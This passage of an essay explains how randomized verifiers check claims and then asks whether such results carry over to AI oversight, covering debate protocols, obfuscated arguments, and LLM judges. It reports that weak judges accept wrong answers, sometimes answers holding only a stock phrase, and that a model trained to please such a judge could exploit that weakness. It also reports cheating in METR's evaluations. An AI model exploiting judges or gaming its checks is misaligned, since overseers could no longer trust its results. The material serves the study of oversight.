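Suppose neither computer tosses coins, so that the message depends only on the file in Lisbon. There are 2ⁿ possible files but only 2ⁿ − 1 strings shorter than n bits. If every message were shorter than n bits, two different files x and y would have the same message. An Oslo computer holding x would then receive that message whether the Lisbon file was x or y, so it could not accept x and reject y. Some files therefore need a message of at least n bits, which is as long as the file itself.

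Ashby's proof is a pigeonhole argument of the same kind. Each message can suit only one file, just as each of the photographer's settings suited only one subject, so 2ⁿ files need 2ⁿ messages. A longer conversation doesn't help. If the computers exchange the same messages when both hold x as when both hold y, they also exchange those messages when the Lisbon computer holds x and the Oslo computer holds y, because what each computer sends depends only on its own file and the messages so far. The Oslo computer would then accept a wrong copy.

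With coins, the computers can compare fingerprints of the two files instead:

1. Each computer treats the bits of its file as the coefficients of a polynomial of degree at most n − 1.
2. The Lisbon computer picks a random number a from the q remainders modulo a prime q. It sends a and the value of its polynomial at a.
3. The Oslo computer works out the value of its own polynomial at a. It accepts if the two values are equal.

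For example, the file 1011 gives 1 + X² + X³, and the wrong copy 1101 gives 1 + X + X³. With q = 17 and a = 5, the polynomials' values are 15 and 12, so the Oslo computer rejects. The two polynomials agree only at 0 and 1, so this wrong copy passes for 2 of the 17 choices of a.

A correct copy always passes, but a wrong copy has a different polynomial, which can agree with the right one at no more than n − 1 values of a. For a file of a million bits and a prime q just below 2⁴⁰, the soundness error is at most 999,999/q, or about 0.9 in a million. The number a and the value of the polynomial take 40 bits each, so the message has 80 bits instead of a million.

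A message of 80 bits cannot carry more than 80 bits of information about the file, so a great many wrong copies must look right to a computer that has only this message. The check can still catch a wrong copy, because the set of wrong copies that look right changes with a, and the contractor has to settle on a copy before the Lisbon computer chooses a. The log in the earlier example could not separate a breach from an innocent history because it was the same for both every time.

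### Where the counting returns

If the Lisbon computer always used the same a, its fingerprint would have about 2⁴⁰ possible values for 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible files. On average, about 2⁹⁹⁹⁹⁶⁰ files would share each value, which is the r/c of Ashby's theorem. A contractor who knew a could find a wrong copy with the right fingerprint by trial and error, typically after about a trillion attempts.

A counting argument also sets a minimum size for the family of fingerprints from which the coin flips select one. Suppose the family has N members, each producing 40 bits. For every pair of different files, at least one member must give different results, or no sequence of flips would tell the two apart. The results of all N members together must therefore identify the file. These results total 40N bits, so for a million-bit file, N must be at least 25,000.

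A family that small would not keep the error below one in a million, which requires that any two different files agree on no more than a millionth of the members. Any selection of slightly more than a millionth of the family must then identify the file by itself, so the selection needs at least 25,000 members and the whole family about 25 billion. Picking one of 25 billion at random takes about 35 coin flips. The polynomial method uses 40, which is close to the minimum for any 40-bit fingerprint.

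There is also a limit on how short the message can be. Suppose it has c bits and the Oslo computer gives the wrong verdict at most a third of the time. For any given file, the coin tosses in Lisbon give each of the 2ᶜ possible messages some probability. Instead of tossing coins, the Lisbon computer could send a list of these probabilities, from which the Oslo computer could calculate how likely it would have been to accept. Rounding each probability to c + 3 binary places changes the result by at most an eighth, too little to confuse two thirds with one third. The list therefore gives the correct verdict without coins, so its length, 2ᶜ × (c + 3) bits, must be at least n bits.

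For a million-bit file, c = 15 gives a list of only 589,824 bits, so the message needs at least 16 bits. The polynomial method with a prime just below 2²² uses 44 bits and has an error of less than one in four. The list argument also works for longer conversations and other problems. It shows that coins can reduce the number of bits exchanged to about the logarithm of the number needed without them, but no further. In this setting, specialists use "private" for coins that the two computers do not share, not for coins hidden from a prover.

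If the computers do share coins, and the contractor cannot see them before making the copy, the message can be shorter still. The coins select a random set of positions, and the computers compare whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. Two different files give different answers half the time. Twenty such checks take 20 bits, with an error probability below one in a million, for a file of any length. But each check uses one coin per position in the file, so the million-bit file needs 20 million shared coins. A better way of selecting positions could use far fewer, though it would still need at least 36, by the argument about families.

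The saving disappears if the Oslo computer must never accept a wrong copy, whatever the coins show. Each file has some message that might lead the Oslo computer to accept a correct copy. If two different files x and y shared such a message, the Lisbon computer holding x might send it to an Oslo computer holding y, which might then accept a wrong copy. So 2ⁿ files again need 2ⁿ different messages. At least one of these has n bits or more, and fewer than one in a thousand can be shorter than n − 10 bits.

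The fingerprint never rejects a correct copy, so ruling out that mistake requires nothing extra. It is also much easier to prove that two files differ than that they are the same. Someone who knew both files could prove they differ by giving a position where they don't match and the bit one of them has there, which takes 21 bits for a million-bit file.

### Spot checks and the places they can reach

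Randomness can also reduce how much a verifier has to read. A verifier normally has to read the whole of a certificate, such as a completed sudoku, because the only mistake might be in the last square. The PCP theorem of 1992, named after probabilistically checkable proofs, shows that a prover can rewrite any NP certificate so that the verifier reads only a fixed number of bits, at positions chosen at random, however long the certificate is. If the claim is false, the verifier rejects at least half the time, whatever the prover has written.

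The verifier can read so little because the prover first rewrites the proof in a longer, highly redundant form. Any attempt to support a false claim then leaves faults in a large share of the places the verifier might check. Without the rewriting, there might be only one bad place in a thousand, which random reading would rarely find, as the earlier example of a verifier with 20 inspections showed.

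A randomised verifier needs enough coin tosses to be able to reach every part of the proof. If r tosses alone decide which q places it reads, there are 2ʳ possible results, so it can reach at most q × 2ʳ places. With three readings and 18 tosses, that is 786,432 places, so at least 213,568 bits of a million-bit proof could contain anything without affecting the verdict. Nineteen tosses are the fewest that can cover the proof. If the verifier may choose later places based on what it has already read, each result of the tosses can lead to 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different places, and 18 tosses are enough.

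The coverage bound alone does not make a check sound, because a verifier that can reach every place in the proof may still read the wrong combinations. With enough time, however, a verifier could check the proof without tossing coins by going through all 2ʳ possible results. The coins select a small sample of that complete inspection.

### Verifiers that cannot count

Both of these verifiers can handle numbers that grow with the problem, such as a 40-bit fingerprint or a position in a long proof. A finite-state verifier is the most literal case of a verifier with little variety, because it has a fixed number of internal states however long the claim is. It has a reading head that moves back and forth over the claim one symbol at a time, a source of coins, and a single cell through which it exchanges symbols with the prover. With 1,000 states it has about 10 bits of memory, too few to store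 a position in a long text.

Condon's *The Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proof Systems* describes how such a verifier can check that a text is a palindrome, i.e. that it reads the same backwards as forwards, using a method from Cynthia Dwork and Larry Stockmeyer's *Finite State Verifiers I* (1992). The prover sends the text repeatedly, one symbol at a time. Before each repetition, the verifier secretly tosses a coin. On heads, it compares what it receives with the text from left to right, and on tails, from right to left. It accepts if every comparison succeeds.

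Suppose the text is "abab", which is not a palindrome. If the prover sends "abab", the right-to-left comparison fails, and if it sends "baba", the left-to-right comparison fails. Whatever it sends, at least one of the two fails, so it passes k rounds with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. Twenty rounds bring the error below one in a million and need only twenty coin flips, however long the text is.

A prover that could see each coin toss would send whichever version would pass. Dwork and Stockmeyer proved that every finite-state verifier with public coins has this weakness, so none can check palindromes, however long it runs. Condon outlines the proof, which is another pigeonhole argument.

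In a text that consists of a string w followed by w backwards, the first half affects the rest of the check only through a list of probabilities. The list gives the probability that the head, after entering w at a given end in a given state, leaves at each end in each state. With s states, the list has 4s² entries however long w is. There are 2ᵐ strings of m letters when each letter is a or b, but the number of noticeably different lists grows only as a power of m. For large enough m, two different strings w and v must therefore have almost the same list.

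A dishonest prover can now present v followed by the reverse of w. The prover answers as if the text were the palindrome beginning with v while the head is in the first half, and the palindrome beginning with w while the head is in the second half. The verifier accepts almost as often as it would for a true palindrome, which is too often. This works only because public coins let the prover follow the head's position. In the check with hidden coins, the prover can't tell which way the head is moving, so it doesn't know when to switch palindromes.

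With public coins, these verifiers can still check, for instance, that a text has the letter b exactly in the middle, if the prover points out the centre. A finite-state machine with coins but no prover cannot do this. Hidden coins are strictly more powerful here, and the proof relies on no unproven assumption. For polynomial-time verifiers, by contrast, Goldwasser and Sipser showed that public coins can replace hidden ones.

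### Exponential problems and endless checks

Dwork and Stockmeyer also showed that finite-state verifiers with hidden coins can check every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time (at most 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c, where n is the length of the claim). The prover sends a record of a computation line by line, and each line is at most a fixed multiple of the claim's length. The verifier picks a symbol in one line and checks that the corresponding symbol in the next line follows from it.

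The verifier would normally have to remember a position to find the corresponding symbol. It has too few states for that, so it measures the distance by moving its head along the claim. Condon calls this using the input as a "ruler". The verifier also can't give every position in the record an equal chance of being chosen, so it uses a simple rule that favours early symbols.

The expected number of steps may be doubly exponential, growing like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For n = 10 that is already 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits. If the verifier must finish in polynomial expected time, it can still check palindromes and at least one NP-complete problem (one as hard as any in NP).

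A finite-state verifier can check even more claims if it only has to avoid accepting false ones and may run forever instead of rejecting them. *On the Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proofs* (Condon and Lipton, 2005; a later version of a 1989 paper) shows that such a verifier can check any claim that some computer program could eventually confirm. One such claim is that a given program will stop. Running the program will eventually confirm this if it does stop, although no general method can decide whether programs stop.

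The prover in their method repeatedly sends the record of a run by a simple machine with two counters. It writes the value of each counter as a row of identical letters. The verifier has to compare the lengths of successive rows, and since it can't count them, it plays a game with coins. For rows of i and j letters, it tosses four batches:

1. Two coins for each letter in the first row, or 2i coins.
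2. Two coins for each letter in the second row, or 2j coins.
3. One coin for each letter in both rows, or i + j coins.
4. Another i + j coins in the same way.

For each batch, the verifier only has to remember whether every coin so far has shown heads. If the rows are equally long, all four batches have the same size, so "all heads" is just as likely in the first two as in the last two. If the rows have 3 and 13 letters, the first batch has only 6 coins and shows all heads with probability 1 in 64, compared with 1 in 65,536 for a batch of 16 coins. The verifier also checks that both lengths leave the same remainder when divided by a fixed number, so unequal rows that pass this check differ in length by a wide margin.

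A pair of batches wins a run only if it wins every comparison in it. The verifier keeps requesting copies of the run until one pair has won a fixed number of times. It rejects if the first pair reaches that number before the second has won at all, and accepts otherwise. If the number is 20 and the record is correct, the chance of a wrong rejection is 1/2²⁰. But each comparison of two rows of 50 letters uses batches of 100 coins, and a given batch shows all heads only about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so keeping the number of states fixed requires a very long time and very many coin tosses.

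If the program never stops, a dishonest prover can keep sending steps forever while the verifier keeps reading. The verifier has met the standard because it has not accepted a false claim, but a user waiting for a verdict can't tell whether the claim is false or the check needs more time.

If the verifier must reach a verdict with high probability on every claim, it can no longer check whether programs stop. Condon and Lipton prove that it can then handle only problems that an alternating machine can solve in doubly exponential time. An alternating machine is a theoretical computer that works out the result of a two-player game. A large gap remains between this limit and the exponential-time problems that such verifiers are known to handle.

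The proof depends on how long a prover can delay the end of the interaction. A random process with n states and fixed probabilities, if it can stop at all, stops within a number of steps exponential in n. If an opponent can switch between two sets of probabilities at each step, the delay can become doubly exponential. A prover has this kind of influence through its messages.

### A fixed number of coins

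Many of these verifiers make up for their small memory by tossing a great many coins. In *Finite state verifiers with constant randomness*, Say and Yakaryılmaz (2011) studied verifiers for which both the memory and the number of coin tosses are fixed. With hidden coins, such a verifier can check exactly the problems in the class NL. These are the problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a verifier can check in a single pass, using memory proportional to the logarithm of the claim's length. One example is deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets.

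The method relies on the fact that a finite-state machine with enough reading heads, say k, can solve any problem in NL if it can make lucky guesses. The prover supplies the guesses and lists the symbols under all k heads at every step. The verifier has only one head, so it uses its coins to choose one of the k and follows that head through the whole list. To support a false claim, the prover must lie about at least one head without knowing which head the verifier is following.

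Choosing one of eight heads at random takes three coin flips, and a lie about a single head has a 7/8 chance of going undetected in each round. Bringing the error below one in a million takes 104 rounds, or 312 flips, regardless of the claim's length. But as with spot checks, the flips must be able to select anything the prover could lie about, because a verifier that never followed the eighth head would never catch a lie about it.

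Two coins are the smallest useful number. With one coin, the verifier's computation can go only two ways, each with probability one half. If either way gives a wrong answer, the error is at least one half, which is too high. If neither does, the verifier doesn't need the coin. Two coins are enough to check some problems that a finite-state machine cannot solve alone.

Say and Yakaryılmaz also found that the coins help here only if they are secret and there is a prover. With a fixed number of public coins, the verifier can check only the regular languages, which a finite-state machine can already solve with no coins or help. Without a prover, even a polynomial number of coins gives a finite-state machine no extra power. A prover that answers questions is no better than one that only sends a certificate, even if the verifier's memory can grow with the logarithm of the claim's length.

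A prover can also cheat by never finishing its list. By lying about one head, it can keep the verifier running forever whenever the verifier happens to be following another. The verifier can guard against this by randomly rejecting some claims at the start, but this makes it less reliable. With two heads, its error is guaranteed to be at most 3/8, and with eight the bound rises to 63/128, barely better than a coin toss.

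Gezer and Say combine a fixed number of hidden coins with a polynomial number of public ones in *P has polynomial-time finite-state verifiers* (2025). Such a verifier can check exactly the problems in P, those a computer can solve in polynomial time. Its expected running time is polynomial, apart from an arbitrarily small chance that a dishonest prover keeps it running forever. Nobody knows whether polynomial-time finite-state verifiers can check all of P without that risk, even with unlimited hidden coins.

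These verifiers can't count their own steps, so they have no ordinary way to stop after a set time. Gezer and Say solve this by sending the head on random walks along the claim. A walk on a longer claim usually takes longer, so a series of walks serves as a rough clock. The verifier again uses the length of the claim to make up for having too little memory.

The main results for finite-state verifiers are:

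| Coins | Problems the verifier can check |
|---|---|
| Fixed number, public | Only the regular languages |
| Fixed number, hidden | Exactly NL |
| Fixed number hidden, polynomial number public | Exactly P, in expected polynomial time, with a small risk of running forever |
| Any number, public | More than the regular languages, but not all of P |
| Any number, hidden, verdict required | At least everything solvable in exponential time |
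| Any number, hidden, no verdict required on false claims | Everything that a program can eventually confirm |

A second prover can also help. *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (2012) studies debates in which one prover argues for a claim and the other argues against it. A verifier with fixed memory and a fixed number of coin tosses can check such debates for every problem in P, although it may fail to reach a verdict on false claims. It has to read the debate in order.

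A finite-state verifier can check every problem that any computer can decide if it has two untrusted provers that cannot communicate. Condon explains that the verifier uses the provers as its memory. It gives each of them random-looking data about what it needs to store. Each set of data is meaningless alone, but the verifier can combine the two to recover the contents, so its own memory can stay small.

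### Escape or exchange

A defender of Ashby's law can point out that a verifier's variety can grow with the length of the claim even when its number of states is fixed. A verifier with 1,000 states reading a claim of a million symbols can be in any state with its head at any position. That gives about a billion combinations, or 30 bits, compared with 10 bits for the states alone. The verifier can also read the claim any number of times. In a million steps it may read a million symbols, although it can store only a tiny part of them at any one time. Ashby's rule that a large selection can consist of many small ones covers this case.

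On this view, the coin flips and the extra time make up for variety that the verifier lacks elsewhere. Fingerprints still need a family large enough to separate every pair of files, and spot checks still need to cover the proof, so counting arguments like Ashby's still apply to randomised verifiers. This supports the claim that randomness changes the form of the requirement without removing it.

A defender of the verifier can accept all this and still have a good answer to the original objection that an overseer needs a separate response for everything the stronger party might do. In the file comparison, the message needs only 80 bits instead of a million, and doubling the length of the file adds only about two more. For palindromes, twenty coins are enough at any length.

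None of these minimum requirements depends on the prover's computing power. The archive needs a larger family of fingerprints for a longer file or a smaller error, but not for a contractor with more computing power.

The results for finite-state verifiers support this answer to different degrees. The palindrome check is practical, and the checks for NL are practical in principle. The general method for exponential-time problems shows that a very small memory can be enough, but a verifier that needs 2¹⁰²⁴ steps for a claim of ten symbols is too slow to protect anyone. A defender of the law would count time as one of the resources the verifier needs.

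## Whether the result carries over to the oversight of AI systems

The verifiers in these proofs are exact algorithms, and the claims they check have exact definitions. When someone asks an AI system to draft a long contract, a person has to judge whether every clause is acceptable. Acceptability has no exact definition, and the person judging may be tired, hurried or wrong.

Sum-check cannot handle a claim that depends on human judgement, because it ends with the verifier computing a polynomial at a random point. A lawyer can say whether a clause is acceptable, but cannot judge a point between two clauses. Complexity theorists model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing its working. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that Shamir's theorem and the PCP theorem do not hold in general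 for computations that consult an oracle.

### Debate between two provers

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way round this problem in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides between them. Suppose one system, the proposer, claims that a long computation ends in "yes" and states what the computation looked like halfway through. The other system, the critic, picks the half that it thinks contains a mistake, and the proposer then states what the computation looked like at the midpoint of that half. Twenty rounds of this narrow a million steps down to one, which the judge can check. The method still works if the steps involve human judgement, because the judge can answer the last question directly.

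In the original theory of debate, an honest debater might need an exponential amount of computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debates in which the honest side needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They call this doubly-efficient debate because the judge also does far less work than the debaters.

Their main theorem allows for people disagreeing on a question. At each step that needs a judgement, the proposer states the probability that a person would say yes. Each debater then contributes a random number, so that neither controls the result, and the combined number determines which answer the computation uses. The critic can stop the debate at any step and challenge the stated probability. For example, the proposer might leave a study out of a literature review and claim that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it.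 If the critic objects, the judge puts that one question to human raters and compares their answers with the claim.

The theorem covers any procedure of T steps that is K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of each judgement changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most about K times that amount. The debate needs a number of human judgements proportional to K², so a longer procedure needs no more of them if K is fixed. If the debater on the correct side plays well, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking a majority vote would reduce both errors to around 1%.

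For some procedures, K grows in proportion to T, and the debate then saves nothing. Even when K is small, the fixed number of judgements can be very large. In the published protocol, the judge collects 192d² log 100 answers to the challenged question, where d is 150K rounded up. With K = 1 and natural logarithms, that is about 20 million answers, because the judge has to detect differences in probability as small as 1/600. If people always gave the same answer to the same question, checking a single step would be enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with different constants that they advise readers to trust over the published ones.

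The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and can write out an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. The judge or the other debater must be able to question separate copies of a debater, and those copies must be unable to communicate with each other.

In an interactive proof, the verifier's own procedure protects it against every prover. Debate gives up this protection, because a false claim fails only if a capable critic attacks it. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate requires two AI systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful, and they doubt that this is realistic.

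### How little the judge has to read

The critic reduces the judge's work, which *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures by counting the bits that the judge must read. Suppose the proposer writes down the output of every gate in a logic circuit with s gates, and the critic names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads log₂ s bits to identify the gate, one bit for its stated output, and two bits for its inputs. For a billion gates, that is about 33 bits.

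The coverage limit on spot checks also applies here, with the critic's message in place of the coins. A judge that makes ℓ readings can reach fewer than 2^ℓ places. If the right answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge therefore needs more than log₂ n readings, or about 20 for a million bits.

Tossing coins helps the judge little once there is a critic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a judge who tosses coins and is wrong up to a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 readings. For any position in the input, they construct a debate that could have taken place about either of two inputs, which differ only at that position but have opposite answers. A judge who doesn't read that position cannot tell the two inputs apart. These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the mistake if there is one.

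### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Suppose a large number is the product of two secret primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows it is not. The dishonest debater then divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the other debater would have to find a factor to say which, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

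*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the critic an easier task. The prover splits its claim into parts, and the critic, now called the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. It earns a reward only if it correctly identifies an error and its direction. Here the estimator can give each range a one-in-ten chance of containing a factor. If the prover cannot find the factor either, it has no reliable way to show that these estimates are wrong.

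A true argument must be stable to win, meaning that if each part has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug show that it works, and two thirds of them do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4, so a 5% chance of error in each study means at most a 20% chance that the conclusion is wrong. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100, so even a 1% chance of error per step could make it worthless.

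Stability matters only for completeness. An honest estimator can defeat a false argument whether or not the argument is stable, but an honest prover may lose with a true argument that isn't stable enough. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, caused by the preprint's definition of stability.

The rewards that separate honest from dishonest provers can be tiny. An argument with d levels of subclaims guarantees an honest prover an average reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/4,096 for ρ = 4 and d = 5. The estimator's inaccuracy, η, must be well below this, and the theorem's limit on its computing effort grows as 1/η². Even at η = 1/4,096, 1/η² is about 17 million.

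### One prover and many human judgements

Chen and colleagues return to a single prover, so they don't need an honest opponent. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that a single prover cannot work for every computation that consults an oracle. If the computation's result depends on every one of the oracle's answers being right, the verifier has to check them all.

Some computations are robust: their result stays the same if a small fraction of the answers change. Suppose a procedure uses a million human judgements and tolerates errors in 1% of them. To support a false result, the prover must falsify more than 10,000 answers, and 459 random checks would have less than a 1% chance of missing all of them. A procedure with two million judgements and the same tolerance needs the same number of checks. The full protocols must also establish that the prover asked the right questions, because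 later questions may depend on earlier answers.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on a few of their answers means little. They suggest that asking several people the same question could make more tasks robust. This would not work for one of their own examples, a long contract in which every passage must be right. If five people judge each of 1,000 passages, a prover can hide one bad passage by changing three of the 5,000 answers. Repetition protects against careless reviewers, but the bad passage still accounts for only one answer in a thousand.

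### A verifier who makes mistakes

A person may also carry out an easy check incorrectly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, include such mistakes in the mathematics. In their example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no clashes, and the organiser tests the claim against the records. The organiser lists the J requirements that the schedule must meet and draws one at random in each round. If there is a clash, a correct check misses it with probability at most q = 1 − 1/J. If the organiser carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, a false claim passes a round with probability at most

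q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

Each passed check multiplies the evidence by 1/q̄. The organiser accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ and rejects it as soon as a check fails. The probability of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ, whatever the AI system answers. The organiser can also follow up suspicious entries, but must keep some random draws, because only these have a known chance of exposing a clash.

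For ten requirements and a δ of 5%, the formulas give these results if the AI system always answers adequately:

| Chance of carrying out a check correctly | Checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29 | 100% |
| 99% | 29 | 75% |
| 90% | 32 | 3% |

An organiser who gets one check in ten wrong needs only three extra checks to keep the same protection against false claims. But completeness, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim, falls almost to zero, because every extra round is another chance to reject a good schedule by mistake. The last column gives minimum values, since an organiser who makes a mistake may still pass the check. With a more powerful check that exposed a false claim half the time, as Freivalds' check does, the same organiser would need six checks, and completeness would rise to 53%.

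Zhang and colleagues simulated both roles with language models, so their results do not show how large c is for human reviewers.

All of these guarantees rest on a definite standard of correctness, a stated claim and an efficient check.

### Trained models as judges

Companies and researchers often use another AI model as the judge. Like a verifier in a proof, the model either accepts or rejects, but usually nobody has proved a limit on how often it accepts a false claim.

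In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) tried to train a model to do the verifier's job, which was to decide whether a Python program did what a plain-English description required. For each problem, they took two correct solutions and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one, typically by changing about seven characters. They used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and the more capable GPT-4o as the prover, and trained both for eight rounds.

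Verifiers that exchanged several messages with one or two provers were around 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone. Part of this advantage probably came from a weak baseline. When Hammond and Adam-Day changed the training method, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the effects on the other verifiers were small and mixed.

Soundness concerns the worst case, so Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test item ten times and counted the items on which the verifier was wrong every time. Most of the interactive methods did better than the lone verifier on this measure too. But a test on a sample of programs cannot establish an error limit for every false claim and every prover, and they warn against treating their methods as a guarantee of safety. They add that the training partly rewards the prover for misleading the verifier, which could also make models better at manipulating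 people.

Judges that ask no questions can do badly against capable models. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, without access to the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from the weak model Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every model had given at least one wrong answer, so differences in the problems do not explain the gap.

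Most judges reliably accepted correct answers. But if half of Qwen3-32B's answers were wrong and the judge accepted every correct one, about 45% of the accepted answers would be wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models made more obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models tended to carry an early mistake through an otherwise coherent argument. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the pattern is more informative than the exact rates.

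*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on errors by automatic verifiers, reports that language models used as judges sometimes accept an answer containing only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Such answers raised the average rate of false acceptance to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, but only to 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. A model trained to get its answers accepted by a judge like Llama-3-70B could find and exploit this weakness.

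The review also reports that a language model checking ordinary answers to one set of mathematics problems accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. If repeated checks were independent, requiring an answer to pass 13 of them would reduce the chance of accepting a wrong answer to less than one in a million, but a correct answer would pass all 13 only about 10% of the time.

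Repeated checks by similar models are unlikely to be independent. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats each wrong answer as having its own chance of being accepted, which may be close to 100% for some. If a judge always accepts one third of wrong answers and always rejects the rest, its average error stays at one third even after a thousand checks. Freivalds' check avoids this because its error limit holds for every wrong matrix. Asking a model the same question again with different random settings has no such guarantee.

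Asking questions helps a judge model only if it can evaluate the replies. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which studies models that challenge each other over several rounds, notes that a judge near the limit of its own competence may reject sound arguments as well as miss flawed ones.

### When the test itself is wrong

Programming benchmarks use tests instead of model judges to pass or fail each answer. This avoids a judge's careless mistakes, but the tests can still apply the wrong standard. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions, which is a failure of completeness. OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, so the share in the whole benchmark is probably lower.

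The opposite mistake is to credit a result that does not deserve it. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, ran into this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Its figures depended on whether cheating counted as success. Random checks and extra repetitions would not settle this, because someone first has to decide what counts as success.

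### What undecidability rules out

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of every general AI system. Unlike the original objection, this argument does not depend on how many responses the overseer has. It relies partly on Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no algorithm can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to systems that rewrite their own code, arguing that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change.

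Checking a single claim may still be possible. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, although the work may be impractically hard. The paper describes the task as PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. If the task is also in PSPACE, Shamir's theorem gives it an interactive proof, but this still requires an exact description of the system and of what counts as safe.

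Rice's theorem concerns an algorithm that must give the right answer about every program without help. A proof checker can do less and still be useful, because it may reject a safe program that comes with no adequate proof. Condon and Lipton's finite-state verifier can confirm that a program stops, although no algorithm can decide this for all programs. Claims that a program will never do something are harder, since no general method can confirm all the true ones. Some AI systems might therefore be safe even if no one can prove it to a verifier.

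Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any supervisor capable of auditing a general AI system must itself be a general AI system, and would therefore need its own supervisor. This may be true of a supervisor that has to certify everything the system could do, but a short program with no general abilities can check a matrix product, whatever system produced it. However, this check doesn't show what else the system might do.
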